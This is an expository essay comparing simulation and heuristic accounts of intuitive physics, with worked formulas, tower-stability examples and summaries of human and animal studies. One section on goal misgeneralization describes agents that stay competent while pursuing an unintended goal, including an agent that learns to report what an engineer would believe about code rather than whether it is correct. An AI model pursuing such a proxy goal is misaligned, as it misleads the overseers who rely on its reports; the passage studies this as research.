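# Simulation or heuristics in physical reasoning, and what each predicts about behaviour in new situations

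## The simulator account and the heuristics account

Intuitive physics is the ability to predict what objects will do, such as whether a shelf will hold, where a dropped cup will land, or how far a jug can tip before it spills. People make these predictions quickly and without being taught, and some of their errors are systematic. Cognitive scientists have argued for decades about how people do it. The simulator account holds that the mind builds a rough copy of the scene and runs it forward, something like the physics program in a video game. According to the heuristics account, people rely on a large set of rules that each work for one kind of situation. Several recent models combine the two.

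The same question applies to artificial neural networks. A network trained on videos of falling objects may have learned something that works like a simulator, or just shortcuts that happen to suit those videos. The two can be very hard to tell apart on familiar cases.

### One tower, two ways to answer

In *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*, Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013) asked volunteers whether a tower of ten slightly carelessly stacked blocks would fall. They also built a program that predicts the outcome by simulation. A simulator here is a mechanism that represents the state of a scene and updates it step by step, so that one run can be used to answer many different questions.

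The simulator's input is a list of blocks, with the three-dimensional position, shape and weight of each, whereas a picture of the tower is a flat grid of colours. Battaglia and colleagues started their program from the true layout instead of modelling vision, and shifted the blocks at random to represent the uncertainty of a person looking at a picture. The program best matched people's answers when the typical shift was about a fifth of a block's shorter side.

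The program next applies an update rule. *Physics Engines as Cognitive Models of Intuitive Physical Reasoning* (Davis, Marcus and colleagues, 2021) describes the rule in general terms: given the complete state of the world at time T, it computes the complete state at time T + Δ, where Δ is a small increment. In the tower, a block whose weight hangs past its support tips by a fraction of a degree, and the program checks whether it now touches anything. The program then uses the new state to compute the state at T + 2Δ, and repeats this until the blocks come to rest or the time runs out. It answers by counting the blocks that fell.

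A single run settles little, since it began from a single guess about where the blocks are. So the program starts again from another guess, adds a slight push such as a draught might give, and averages the proportion of fallen blocks over all the runs. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A simulation-heuristics dual-process model for intuitive physics*, write one step of a run like this:

sₜ₊₁ = φ(sₜ + ε, fₜ)

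Here sₜ is the state of the scene at step t, fₜ the outside forces, φ the deterministic laws of motion, and ε a random error drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero. This version adds new error at every step, while the tower program added it to the starting positions and forces. Researchers call this type of simulator a noisy Newton model. It uses roughly correct physics but starts from uncertain perceptions, so its answers vary across sampled runs.

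The same simulator can answer "Which way will it fall?" without any new physics. It runs as before, and the program takes the average final position of the fallen blocks. Smith, Hamrick and colleagues (2024), in *Intuitive physics as probabilistic inference*, express this with a query Q that applies to both present and future states. "Where is the ball?" is Q(s), and "Where will the ball be?" is Q(Φ(s)), where s is the present state and Φ is the simulator.

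On the heuristics account, a person could answer the first question with something as simple as "if it's tall, it'll fall". A heuristic is a cheap rule that maps a few features of a scene straight to one kind of answer, without computing what happens in between. The person notes the height and answers. The rule may take in more features than one, and Li and colleagues use a weighted sum:

J = ω₁x₁ + ω₂x₂ + … + ωₙxₙ + b

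J is the judgment, the x's are features, and the weights ω and the constant b come from fitting the formula to correct answers. Their own task was to judge how far a cup of marbles must tilt before a marble drops out, and the features were the size and shape of the marbles, the shape of the cup and how full it was. The formula has no term for the state of the cup when it is halfway over. The rule about tall towers also wouldn't help predict which way a tower will fall, so that judgment needs a separate rule.

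The tower example is a little unfair to heuristics, because it makes them look like a crude substitute for simulation. Davis and colleagues describe someone who puts several objects in a box, closes the lid and shakes it violently. Simulating the contents gets harder with every added object and every jolt, but anyone who knows that things stay in a closed container can conclude at once that the objects are still in the box. This rule also works when most of the facts are missing. If an airline loses a locked suitcase with a shirt in it, and the suitcase turns up days later in the wrong city, battered but still locked, the shirt is still inside, though nobody knows enough about the journey to simulate it.

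### How the dispute arose

The simulator account is usually traced to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that the mind carries a "small-scale model of external reality" and runs it forward to try out actions. In 1971 Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler provided some experimental support for the idea. They found that the time people took to decide whether two drawn shapes were the same grew with the angle between them, as if people were turning one shape in the mind at a steady speed.

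For a while, research on physical reasoning itself took a different approach. In 1976, Robert Siegler described children's judgments about balance beams as decision trees, in which a child checks one feature and then, depending on the result, another. In 1980, Michael McCloskey, Alfonso Caramazza and Bert Green asked people to draw the path of a ball leaving a curved tube, and many drew it still curving. McCloskey and his colleagues concluded that people hold a coherent but pre-Newtonian theory of motion, in which a moving object carries an "impetus" that keeps it moving as it was. This view matches neither of the two positions above, because an impetus theory is general, like a simulator's physics, but wrong. In 1989, David Gilden and Dennis Proffitt studied how people judge which of two colliding balls is heavier, and tried to explain the judgments by simple cues, such as how fast each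 ball leaves the collision and how sharply it changes direction.

Later researchers reinterpreted much of this evidence. In *Mind Games*, Ullman, Spelke and colleagues (2017) present the simulator account's interpretation. They report that people's predictions came much closer to Newton's laws when the displays and actions were realistic, and that noisy Newton models could reproduce people's mistakes about colliding balls. On this interpretation, people may make these mistakes because they apply the right law to a misperceived speed. The older noisy Newton models covered only one or two simple bodies, but Battaglia and colleagues extended the approach to piles of many objects and claimed that a single simulator could account for several kinds of judgment about them.

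Ullman and colleagues then made the comparison with video games explicit. A game has to produce motion that looks right immediately and on modest hardware, whereas a scientific simulation of a galaxy can take weeks. The brain is in much the same position as the game. Game programmers therefore take shortcuts. They wrap a complicated shape in a plain box to test for collisions, leave walls and floors out of the calculation of forces, and put resting objects "to sleep", which means not updating their motion until something hits them. Each shortcut is also a hypothesis about how the mind works. From the start, though, Ullman and colleagues wrote that they did not expect every part of a game engine to have a mental counterpart, or all physical understanding to depend on a mental game engine.

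Davis and colleagues were not persuaded. They call the simulator account too weak, because people reason easily about cases that no simulation could handle, and too strong, because it predicts better performance than people show on many simple tasks. They add a complaint that comes from programming experience. "Physics engine" does not name one algorithm. To simulate a weight on a string, a programmer must first decide whether the weight is a point, a rigid body or an elastic one, and whether the string is a mere limit on distance or a thing that can tangle. Somebody has to make that choice before the simulation starts, and making it well is already physical reasoning. This seems to me the kind of objection that a better simulator cannot remove, since

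 it concerns what has to happen before any simulator runs.

### Who holds which position now

Hardly anyone defends a pure version of either account. Battaglia and colleagues reported in 2013 that people may fall back on heuristics when a simulation would demand too much time and precision. Davis and colleagues accept that something like simulation sometimes plays a role, but consider it "at most a small part of a larger system". Researchers disagree about how much of physical reasoning relies on simulation and which problems people use it for.

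Researchers who give simulation the larger role in physical reasoning include Joshua Tenenbaum, Peter Battaglia, Tomer Ullman and Kevin Smith. Smith, Hamrick and colleagues suggest that the classic errors may come from a separate system that people use for abstract diagrams and explicit questions about principles. *Physics versus graphics as an organizing dichotomy in cognition* (Balaban and Ullman, 2025) divides mental simulation into a part that computes the physics and a part that renders the picture.

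Critics of the simulator account favour several different alternatives. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus favour logical rules and other forms of inference that tolerate missing information. Ethan Ludwin-Peery and Todd Gureckis, who wrote the 2021 critique with them, reached their position through experiments on human error. *Towards aligned body representations in vision models* (2025) lists first-order logic, pre-Newtonian theories, heuristics and biases, and qualitative reasoning among the proposals made over the years. Developmental psychologists have their own version of the heuristics account. *Object geometry serves humans’ intuitive physics of stability* (2024) gives the example of a child who has seen a half-supported cup fall from a table and expects a half-supported plate to fall too.

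*A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* (2023) points out that a core set of rules about general physical behaviour could apply to as wide a range of situations as a simulator. Success across many situations therefore counts against narrow heuristics but doesn't establish simulation. People might also rely on memory. Smith, Hamrick and colleagues describe a model that estimates which of two colliding objects is heavier from a weighted average of only 50 stored collisions, and does about as well as people. They doubt that the method could work for block towers, because blocks can be arranged in far too many ways for anyone to have seen a close match to each.

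A mixed model is an account in which a reasoner has both a simulator and heuristics and chooses between them or combines them. Sosa, Gershman and Ullman (2022), in *Combining mental simulation and abstract reasoning explains people’s reaction time*, propose one for predictions about a bouncing ball. Li and colleagues use a simple switch: simulate if the run is short, and apply the weighted sum once the simulated time passes a threshold θ. Smith, Battaglia and Tenenbaum (2023), in *Integrating heuristic and simulation-based reasoning in intuitive physics*, base the choice on costs and benefits instead. For a strategy S and a problem P they define the value of computation as

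VoC(S, P) = E[U(S, P) − C(S, P)]

where U is the usefulness of the answer, C the cost of reaching it in effort and time, and E the average over the ways the attempt might turn out. A reasoner should pick the strategy with the highest total value over the problems it expects to meet. A biased rule can therefore beat an accurate simulation if it saves enough effort. Nobody can calculate the value exactly without first trying every strategy, which would defeat the purpose, so people must learn from experience roughly which strategy pays.

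Davis and colleagues reasonably objected that the noisy Newton theory makes no general, testable predictions unless it specifies which problems people solve with it. Mixed models answer this objection by including a rule for when people switch between simulation and heuristics. But a model with two mechanisms can fit almost any result if the modeller chooses the switching point afterwards, so its value depends heavily on whether the switching rule holds up on problems that weren't used to fit it. *Integrating Simulation and Chain-of-thought Reasoning in Multimodal-Language Models For Physical Reasoning* (2026) describes an AI model that trades off simulation against heuristics, inspired by the way people do.

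### Information, stepping and accuracy

Arguments about simulators often conflate three properties that do not always occur together: having information about how the world works, working through that information step by step, and being right.

A world model is information inside a system about how states of its environment lead to other states, whether or not the system steps through those states when it acts. Some writers, such as Balaban and Ullman, use the term more narrowly, for models that simulate the dynamics of the real world. The wider sense is useful because a system could store the fact that an unsupported block falls and never use it to simulate a scene. This distinction matters in practice for AI models. *Chain of Time* (2025) treats it as unclear whether image generators, when asked to show a scene at a later moment, internally simulate it step by step or produce the later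 picture some other way.

The intermediate states of a simulation must also stand for intermediate states of the scene, so working in steps is not enough. Suppose a program stores an object as a grid of numbers and rotates it by swapping rows and columns in a certain order. The first and last grids correspond to real positions of the object, but the grids in between do not, because the object never passes through them as it turns. It is also hard to tell whether people are simulating when they reason in steps. They take longer to work out which way the last gear in a chain will turn when the chain has more gears, but Smith, Hamrick and colleagues note that this fits both a piecemeal simulation and a string of logical inferences from each gear to the next.

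A simulator may run the wrong physics. A program that gave every ball an impetus and updated its position accordingly would still be a simulator, but its balls would curve after leaving the tube. Ullman and colleagues give a more realistic example, the roly-poly toy that rights itself when pushed over. A game engine that replaces the toy with a simplified outline of uniform density puts the centre of mass in the wrong place and predicts that the toy will stay down, which is also what people tend to expect. The closed-container rule, by contrast, is right nearly every time without simulating anything. A single correct or incorrect answer is therefore weak evidence about whether someone is using a simulator. We can learn more from which mistakes occur together, and from what happens when the question or the scene changes.

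### Terms from machine learning

A case is out of distribution if it differs from the cases a system learned from in a way that matters to the task. For example, if a network has learned only from towers of wooden blocks of equal weight, a tower with one lead block near the top is out of distribution.

A probe is a small classifier or regression model that researchers train to estimate a quantity, such as a ball's speed, from a network's internal activations. These activations are the numbers the network computes between its input and its output. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the quantity, but it does not by itself show that the network uses that information.

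Fine-tuning means further training a network that has already learned one task, usually with fewer examples and often for a different task. Researchers can take a network that predicts where a ball will go, fine-tune it to output the force on the ball instead, and see what it carries over from the first task.

A policy is the mapping from what an agent has observed, and any goal it is given, to what it does. Two block-stacking robots have the same policy if they always take the same actions given the same observations and goal, even if one simulates each tower before it moves and the other follows a rule about height.

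## What each account predicts in new situations

Robots that act alike on every training tower can still act differently on a new one. How they differ depends on what has changed from training, and four kinds of change matter most.

In a new-question test, the physical system is familiar but the question is different, for example which way a tower will fall instead of whether it will. In a new range, the question is familiar but a quantity such as speed or mass lies outside the values seen in training. With a broken cue, a feature that used to go with the right answer no longer does. With a new goal, the environment is familiar but the agent is asked or rewarded for a different outcome. A test can combine several of these changes, which makes its result harder to interpret.

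### Towers in which height predicts falling

Suppose that a learner sees only the work of a careless builder. Each joint between two blocks fails with probability 0.2, independently of the others, and a tower stands only if every joint holds. A tower of n blocks has n − 1 joints, so

P(stands) = 0.8ⁿ⁻¹

A two-block tower stands 80% of the time, a four-block tower 51% and a six-block tower about 33%. A learner that uses only height does best by predicting that towers of up to four blocks will stand and taller ones will fall. On an equal mix of two-block and six-block towers, this rule is right about 74% of the time, even though it ignores the blocks' positions. Height is correlated with falling here because the builder had more chances to place a block badly in a taller tower, but height itself does not cause the falls.

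A simulator works from the positions. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *A Comparative Evaluation of Approximate Probabilistic Simulation and Deep Neural Networks*, give the condition for a single column: a block falls if the centre of mass of that block and everything above it does not lie over the block beneath. With two blocks of width 1, the upper one falls if its centre is more than 0.5 to either side of the lower one's. Suppose that the offset looks like 0.4, and that errors in judging it follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2. A noisy Newton model draws possible offsets from around 0.4, and the block falls in every run where the draw exceeds 0.5:

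P(falls) = P(Z > (0.5 − 0.4)/0.2) = P(Z > 0.5) ≈ 0.31

Z is a standard normal variable, and the chance of the block falling off the other side is negligible. If the offset looks like 0.4, the block falls in about 31% of simulation runs, even though a pair with an offset of exactly 0.4 would stand. If the offset looks like 0.1, it falls in about 2% of runs. The height rule gives the same answer for both pairs because both are two blocks tall.

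### When a cue breaks

Someone now stacks ten blocks, each exactly above the last. The height rule predicts a fall, and extending the training pattern to ten blocks would give the tower only a 13% chance of standing. In fact it stands. A simulator with perfect vision gets this right, because every offset is zero. (Ten blocks is also a new range, so a neat six-block tower would be a cleaner test of the cue.)

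With noisy vision the case is less clear-cut. The bottom block has to support the other nine, and a small misjudgment about each of them shifts their common centre of mass. If every offset carries an independent error of 0.2, the standard deviation of that centre of mass, measured from the bottom block, is

0.2 × √((1² + 2² + … + 9²)/9²) ≈ 0.375

The bottom joint therefore gives way in about 18% of runs, compared with 1% for a neat pair. The joints higher up add to the risk, though the tower still stands in most runs. So a person who doubts a tall, neat tower may be applying the height rule or running a noisy simulation. A better look at the tower would show which, because halving the perceptual error cuts the bottom joint's failure rate to below 1% but doesn't change the height rule's prediction, since the viewer could already see how tall the tower was.

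The pattern of errors can be more informative than their number. On four-block towers, Zhang and colleagues found that people judged 93% of the unstable towers correctly but only 38% of the stable ones. Their simulator scored 99% and 41%. A noisy simulation should produce this imbalance because one misplaced block or a slight push can bring down a stable tower but will rarely make an unstable one stable. Zhang and colleagues also trained neural networks to judge stability directly from pictures, which is closer to the heuristics account, and these scored about 90% on both kinds of tower. With 1,000 training pictures instead of 200,000, the networks' overall accuracy fell to about 70%, close to people's 66%, but they still did equally well on stable and unstable towers. The researchers had chosen the simulator's noise and push to match people's answers, so its good overall fit is unsurprising.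 The networks trained on fewer pictures are the more telling comparison because their errors followed a different pattern from people's even though their overall accuracy was similar.

### Outside the trained range

The towers so far have all stood on a level table. Tilt the table under the neat ten-block tower, and it topples once its centre of mass passes over its lower edge. With cubes of side 1, the centre of mass is 5 units up and half a unit in from the edge, so the critical angle θ satisfies

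tan θ = 0.5/5 = 0.1, which gives θ ≈ 5.7°

provided that friction keeps the blocks from sliding. A simulator gets this by turning the direction of gravity by the angle of the table.

The original height rule has no input for tilt, but a learner could fit a new rule by watching someone tilt neat towers of two to six blocks, which topple at angles from 26.6° down to 9.5°. The best straight line through those five angles is never wrong by more than about 2.5°, so it would do well in tests on familiar towers. For ten blocks, the same line gives −9°, which would mean that the tower falls before anyone tilts the table. A heuristic should likewise make small errors within the range of its training values and growing errors outside it. A simulator's errors should stay about the same outside that range, unless the new values bring in physics that it leaves out.

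The fitted line's accuracy also depends on the kind of test. It predicts the angle badly but correctly predicts that taller towers topple sooner, so it would always be right if the question were which of two neat towers topples first.

*A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* gives the example of a squash player who then plays pool. If the player did well at squash by noticing where the ball hit the wall relative to the service line, or how the opponent was standing, those cues are useless in pool. A player who instead predicted the ball's path from its speed and softness can predict the paths of billiard balls the same way, using new values because they are harder, heavier and smoother. Smith and colleagues make the same claim about liquids: someone who has watched an unfamiliar fluid once can estimate how thick it is and predict how it will pour from a different container.

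If people use a mix of simulation and heuristics, their errors should shift from one pattern to another as simulation becomes more demanding. When simulation takes little computation, mistakes should look like those of a noisy simulator, and when it takes many steps, they should follow whatever cue the heuristic uses. Li and colleagues report such a shift in their experiment on tilting cups of marbles. People overestimated the angle needed to spill a marble when it was small and underestimated it when it was large. Whether a situation counts as new for a mixed model therefore depends partly on how much computation it takes to simulate, and a familiar machine with twenty gears may be harder to simulate than a tower of unfamiliar material.

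### Asking something else

Someone who reasons by simulation should do about as well on a new question as on the old one, from the first attempt, and their errors on the two should be correlated. If they misjudge the position of the third block in a tower, they will be wrong about whether the tower falls and wrong in a matching way about where the blocks land.

The heuristic account predicts that a learner must learn a new rule for each new kind of question. Zhang and colleagues note that a network with two outputs, "falls" and "doesn't fall", has no clear way to indicate a direction until someone retrains it with direction labels. If a learner picks up a second rule, its errors on the new question need not be related to its errors on the old one. Rules also tend to give coarse answers. A rule that sorts outcomes into "left" and "right" doesn't predict how far the top block will roll, and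 Smith and colleagues regard this as a general weakness of rules when the answer is a continuous quantity.

The simulator has an advantage only on questions that a forward run can answer. Davis and colleagues list several common tasks that simulation suits poorly, such as planning, designing something, or inferring an object's hidden properties from how it behaved. To work out how a tower looked before it fell, a simulator would have to try many starting positions and keep those that end in the right heap. Poor performance on questions that require reasoning backward from an outcome is therefore weak evidence against simulation.

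A mixed model predicts that people will first answer an unfamiliar question by simulation, if they can simulate it, and that these answers will be slow. With practice, they may find a rule that is good enough, and their answers should then become faster and less detailed. These predictions follow from the value-of-computation formula.

### From mechanism to goal

The same reasoning applies to what an agent tries to achieve. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, start from a standard formula for the value of a situation:

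V(s) = maxₐ [R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)]

V(s) is the total reward the agent can expect from state s if it acts as well as possible. R is the immediate reward for action a, P is the probability that the action leads to state s′, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. P describes how the world works, while R describes the agent's goal. An agent that stores P and R separately can calculate V when it needs to, and can take on a new goal by changing only R. Researchers call such an agent model-based. A model-free agent stores only the total for each state or action, which takes less computation to use but combines information about the world with information about the goal.

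Suppose training has gone slightly wrong. If the agent stores its goal apart from its world model, it could have an accurate P and a mistaken R. It would then pursue the wrong outcome skilfully, and would find another route if its usual one were blocked. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, where an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues something other than what its training was meant to teach. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines this formally, saying that an agent trained on objective U misgeneralizes on new cases if it is robustly capable there with respect to some other objective Ũ, while its policies do very badly by U. In one of its examples, an agent learns to judge whether code is correct from labels that a human engineer got right every time. The agent may have learned to report whether the code is correct, or to report what the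 engineer would say. Both goals lead to the same answers in training, but to different answers on code written to fool the engineer.

If the agent's behaviour comes from a set of triggered rules, it has no separate R that could be wrong. "Toward the exit" is only an observer's description of the combined effect of rules such as "jump at a gap" and "turn left at the red door". If the door is repainted blue, the agent should lose its route and its apparent goal at once. It should stall or wander, whereas an agent with a stored goal would look for another way round. The risk with a stored goal is therefore that the agent is effective at the wrong thing, while the risk with triggered rules is that it stops being effective at anything in particular.

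### Why one odd result rarely settles it

*Institutional AI* (2026) describes a well-known experiment in which agents were trained with a coin always at the right-hand end of a game level. When the coin was somewhere else, the agents ran skilfully past it to the end. This shows that they were not pursuing the coin, but not what mechanism took them to the end. They could have stored the goal "reach the end", or they could have been following triggered rules such as "move right" and "jump over obstacles", since changing the coin's position did not remove the triggers for either rule.

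Inability is another possible explanation. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests basic capabilities before it changes the environment, because an agent that keeps failing may lack the skill rather than the goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) scores agents on the suspected wrong goal as well as the intended one. In one of its games, a mouse needs keys to open chests, and the relevant levels have at most three chests within reach. A mouse that carries more than three keys is probably collecting them for their own sake, and is clearly able to collect them.

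Consistent choices in a new situation can have more than one cause. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach one coloured shape at a time in a maze, then gave them a choice between two. Training did not constrain these choices, but they were largely consistent. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs. A stored ranking of outcomes would produce this consistency, but so would a rule such as "head for whatever looks most like a cross", because objects can trigger it to different degrees. Shape influenced the choices more than colour did, which fits either explanation.

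### Blocking the route and devaluing the reward

Two older tests from animal research do better because they change only one of the two terms in the value formula. For example, a rat might find cheese worth 10 at the end of a maze's left arm and grain worth 4 at the end of the right arm. If the rat is model-free, it stores only "left 10, right 4".

The devaluation test changes R. The experimenter makes the cheese worthless, for instance by letting the rat eat its fill somewhere else, and then watches which way the rat turns. A model-based rat replaces 10 with 0 and goes right. A model-free rat still goes left because its stored total hasn't changed. That total changes only after the rat goes left and finds the cheese worthless, so the experimenter must test the rat before it gets any feedback.

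Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, ran this test on 27 mice that had learned to press a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink. Some had two days on the final training schedule and others had seven, and both groups had learned at a similar rate. Before a ten-minute test with no rewards, each mouse had 45 minutes of free access to the flavour it had worked for or, on another day, to the other flavour, as a control for fullness. Mice with little training pressed far less after having their own flavour, while the overtrained mice pressed about as much on both days. When the researchers suppressed activity in the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region involved in habits, the overtrained mice became sensitive to the devaluation again. This suggests that long training had not erased what the mice knew about the outcome, and that a second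 mechanism had taken control of lever pressing. A mixed model would predict roughly this result for action.

The blocked-route test changes P. *Learning dynamic cognitive map with autonomous navigation* uses simulated animals to revisit a classic maze in which three routes of increasing length lead to food, and the first two share their final stretch. A barrier on route 1 before the shared stretch should send an animal to route 2 on either account, since "if the best way is shut, take the next best" is an easy rule to learn. A barrier on the shared stretch distinguishes the accounts, because the rule still leads to route 2, which is now also blocked, while an animal that uses a map of the maze should go straight to route 3.

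For Russek and colleagues the difference between the two kinds of agent on these tests is one of category and not of speed. Once a model-based agent has learned about the local change, it can choose correctly at a distant starting point without retraining, and a model-free agent in general cannot. They also describe an intermediate mechanism, the successor representation. It stores how often each state tends to follow from the present one, M(s, s′), and computes value as

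V(s) = Σₛ′ M(s, s′) R(s′)

Because R is separate, this agent passes the devaluation test. It can fail the blocked-route test, because M summarizes whole journeys through the maze as it was before the route was blocked. Anyone who ran only the devaluation test could mistake it for an agent that plans ahead step by step. Both tests can also be run without a maze. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a version in which people learn two sequences of three stimuli, each ending in a reward. The experimenters then swap either the rewards or the final stimuli, without showing the opening stimuli again, and ask people which opening stimulus they now prefer.

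de Cothi, Nyberg and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation*, used blocked routes on a larger scale. They put 9 rats, 18 people in virtual reality and three kinds of learning agent through the same 25 mazes, with a hidden goal and ten trials in each. Model-free agents hung about near the obstruction and often never got round it. Model-based agents generally took better routes, but they too made poor choices at first, because nobody had told them what had changed and their map was out of date. Agents with a successor representation began with the model-free agents' mistakes and learned to avoid the dead ends within a few trials. This last kind gave the best account of 70% of the human trials and 60% of the rat trials, though people also showed some signs of planning early in a new maze. An agent that stumbles at a new barrier may therefore still have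 a world model. What it does once it has found the barrier is better evidence.

Neither test is decisive alone. In a 1940s experiment, Edward Tolman and his colleagues closed a roundabout path and offered rats a fan of new ones. According to *Navigating with grid and place cells in cluttered environments*, 19 of 56 rats chose the path that pointed straight at the food, but later researchers criticized the method and had trouble reproducing the result. A model-free agent can also pass if it replays old experiences between trials and updates its stored totals in time. In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) design a devaluation test for AI agents in which one copy gets brief training and another gets long training, but they warn that such a simple task has many possible solutions. They would therefore also silence the pathway from cue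 to response inside the agent and see whether its sensitivity to the outcome returns. The mouse experiment used the same logic, but this method works only if researchers can tell the agent's habit and planning components apart.

### Where the predictions blur

Simulators can also fail in new situations, most obviously because their physics is wrong. *Grounding Intuitive Physics in Perceptual Experience* reports that people overestimate how much an object's mass affects its falling speed, even when they are holding real objects. A simulator with that mistake built in would repeat it in every scene with a falling object. The errors would be consistent across questions, which would make them somewhat easier to recognize.

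A simplification that works for one problem can give wrong answers on another, as with the roly-poly toy. *Modeling The Object Representations Underlying Human Physical Reasoning* (2026) finds early signs that people reason with a shape somewhere between an object's exact outline and its convex hull, the shape of a rubber band stretched around it. This causes no trouble for a brick, but it partly fills the gap in a horseshoe, so someone might expect a ball to bounce off when it would actually pass between the arms. Davis and colleagues mention a model of balls in a container that gives each ball a random path and ignores collisions. The model was good enough for its purpose, but it would fail at billiards because collisions determine where the balls go.

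Errors also grow as a simulation runs. If every step adds an independent error of the same size, and the physics neither damps nor magnifies it, the spread of predictions grows with the square root of the number of steps, so a run four times as long ends with twice the spread. Collisions magnify errors, because a ball that strikes slightly off centre leaves at a noticeably different angle. After enough bounces, even a simulator with correct physics may do no better than guessing, and a heuristic could be more accurate.

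Heuristics generalize well when their cue is causal or close to it. For example, any toy that fits in a box will fit in a larger box of the same shape. Davis and colleagues also give the example of a baseball pitch. Simulating the ball from a glimpse of its release gives a wide scatter of landing points, but an observer who knows that the pitcher is accurate will predict that it ends up near the batter. So success in a new situation counts against a heuristic only if the heuristic's cue is unreliable in that situation, and the experimenter needs some idea of what that cue is.

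Finally, enough heuristics can imitate a simulator on any finite test, since fifty towers need at most fifty rules. The variety of towers makes such a list implausible, just as it counted against relying on memory. With ten possible offsets at each of nine joints, there are a billion different ten-block towers, and tilting the table or asking other questions adds more cases. A learner that does well on a random sample of these towers after seeing only a few thousand must have found something more compact than a list. That could be a simulator, or it could be Zhang and colleagues' stability condition applied joint by joint, which gives the right answer for every one of those towers on a level table without simulating any motion.

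## Evidence that people simulate

A long enough list of rules can match a simulator on any one test, so the best evidence for simulation comes from several tests of the same model. Battaglia and colleagues ran five experiments with different questions and scenes, and tried to explain all the results with one program.

### One model for five experiments

Thirteen people saw each of 60 towers six times and answered "Will this tower fall?" on a scale from 1 to 7. The simulator's answers correlated with their average ratings at 0.92. When the researchers removed the noise, so that the program computed what each tower would really do, the correlation fell to 0.64. The noisy version did better because it reproduced people's mistakes. For example, one tower stood, but almost any small shift in its blocks would have brought it down. It fell in nearly all the noisy runs, and people rated it among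 the least stable in the set.

The figure of 0.92 slightly overstates the model's accuracy, because it describes an average over people and the researchers chose the amount of noise to fit these same ratings. Their second experiment tested the model on a new question without refitting the noise. Ten people turned a line on the screen to show which way a tower would fall, and their average answer was within 45° of the simulator's for 89% of the towers. A random direction would be that close only a quarter of the time.

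The researchers then asked both questions about towers built from blocks of two colours, one colour ten times as heavy as the other. They built pairs of towers with identical shapes and swapped which blocks were heavy. A rule based only on shape must give the same answer for both towers in a pair. People's answers changed between the two towers, and the changes correlated with the simulator's at 0.73 for whether the tower would fall and 0.50 for the direction. The simulator needed one new setting, the weight ratio that people assumed. A ratio of 8 fitted best, and the true ratio of 10 fitted almost as well.

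The last experiment moved furthest from the original task. Ten people looked at tables holding red and yellow blocks, imagined a bump strong enough to knock some of them off, and judged which colour would lose more. The experiment used 12 arrangements of blocks on five tables, four of which had low barriers along some edges. The model used stronger pushes than before, to match the bumps people had seen during practice, and its predictions correlated with their judgments at 0.89. When an arrow showed the direction of the bump, the correlation was 0.86. It dropped to 0.64 for a version of the model that ignored the barriers, but only to 0.82 for one that ignored the arrow, and the smaller drop could be due to chance. So there is good evidence that people took the barriers into account, and weaker evidence that they used the direction.

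Battaglia and colleagues also built a rival model from features such as the number, positions and heights of the blocks. They had to tailor it to each experiment, and it still predicted people's answers less well than the simulator in all five. The simulator also did better in a follow-up where every tower had the same height. This is evidence against the features they tried, but somebody might find better ones, and the researchers put their stimuli and data online so that others could look for them.

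People's ratings did not improve over the six rounds, and another ten people who got no feedback gave almost the same ratings (a correlation of 0.95). People evidently weren't learning a rule for these towers during the experiment, although they could have already learned rules from years of handling objects.

It may seem implausible that anyone runs hundreds of simulations in a few seconds, but people may not need to. If each answer is the average of n independent runs, its variance is

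Var(answer) = Var(one run)/n

so answers based on four runs should scatter half as widely as answers based on one. By comparing the variation in people's repeated answers with the variation in the model's, Battaglia and colleagues estimated that people used roughly three to seven runs per judgment. The model worked nearly as well when they limited it to that number.

### Bouncing balls and collisions

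It is hard to tell from tower ratings where the errors in a simulation come from. Smith and Vul (2013), in *Sources of uncertainty in intuitive physics*, tried to separate errors in seeing a scene from errors in predicting what happens next. People watched a ball move across a screen and pass behind a cover, where it kept moving and bouncing, and they had to move a paddle to catch it. Simple heuristics could not reproduce where people put the paddle. The model that could needed errors in the ball's perceived position and speed, as well as in its predicted motion, including the bounces. One would expect this if people mentally follow the ball along its hidden path.

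However, the model also needed a prior expectation about where balls end up, which Smith and Vul used to explain why people placed the paddle too close to the centre. Davis and colleagues object that the theory gave no reason to expect this bias before it appeared in the data. Even if the explanation is right, "balls usually end up near the middle" is itself a simple rule, so the best account of paddle-catching already combines simulation with a little heuristic reasoning.

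Smith, Dechter and colleagues (2013) asked people to predict which of two targets a moving ball would reach first, and let them revise their answers as it moved. The changing answers often matched a simulation running ahead of the ball. But when the table's layout allowed only one answer, people knew it much earlier than the simulator predicted, as Davis and colleagues point out.

Collisions had been some of the best evidence for heuristics. If two balls collide head-on, the ratio of their masses follows from their speeds before (u) and after (v):

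m₁/m₂ = (u₂ − v₂)/(v₁ − u₁)

Suppose a ball moving at speed 10 hits a stationary ball, and the first ball leaves at speed 2 and the second at speed 8. The ratio of their masses is (0 − 8)/(2 − 10) = 1, so the balls are equally heavy. But people tend to judge the ball that was moving first to be heavier, sometimes even when it is lighter. This is one of the errors that Gilden and Proffitt tried to explain by simple cues.

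Sanborn, Mansinghka and Griffiths (2013), in *Reconciling Intuitive Physics and Newtonian Mechanics for Colliding Objects*, explained the bias with a noisy Newton model instead. If an observer sees the incoming speed as 9 instead of 10, the formula gives 8/7, and the moving ball seems 14% heavier. Errors of this size in both directions would only make the judgments scatter. To get a steady bias, the observer must also think some collisions more likely than others, and Bayes' rule combines the two:

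p(S | O) ∝ p(O | S) p(S)

S is a possible collision, with its masses and speeds, and O is what the observer saw. p(S) is how likely the observer thought that collision was before seeing anything, and p(O | S) is how likely the observer would be to see O if that collision had happened. With this rule, Sanborn and colleagues reproduced several of the effects that others had attributed to heuristics, including the bias towards the moving ball.

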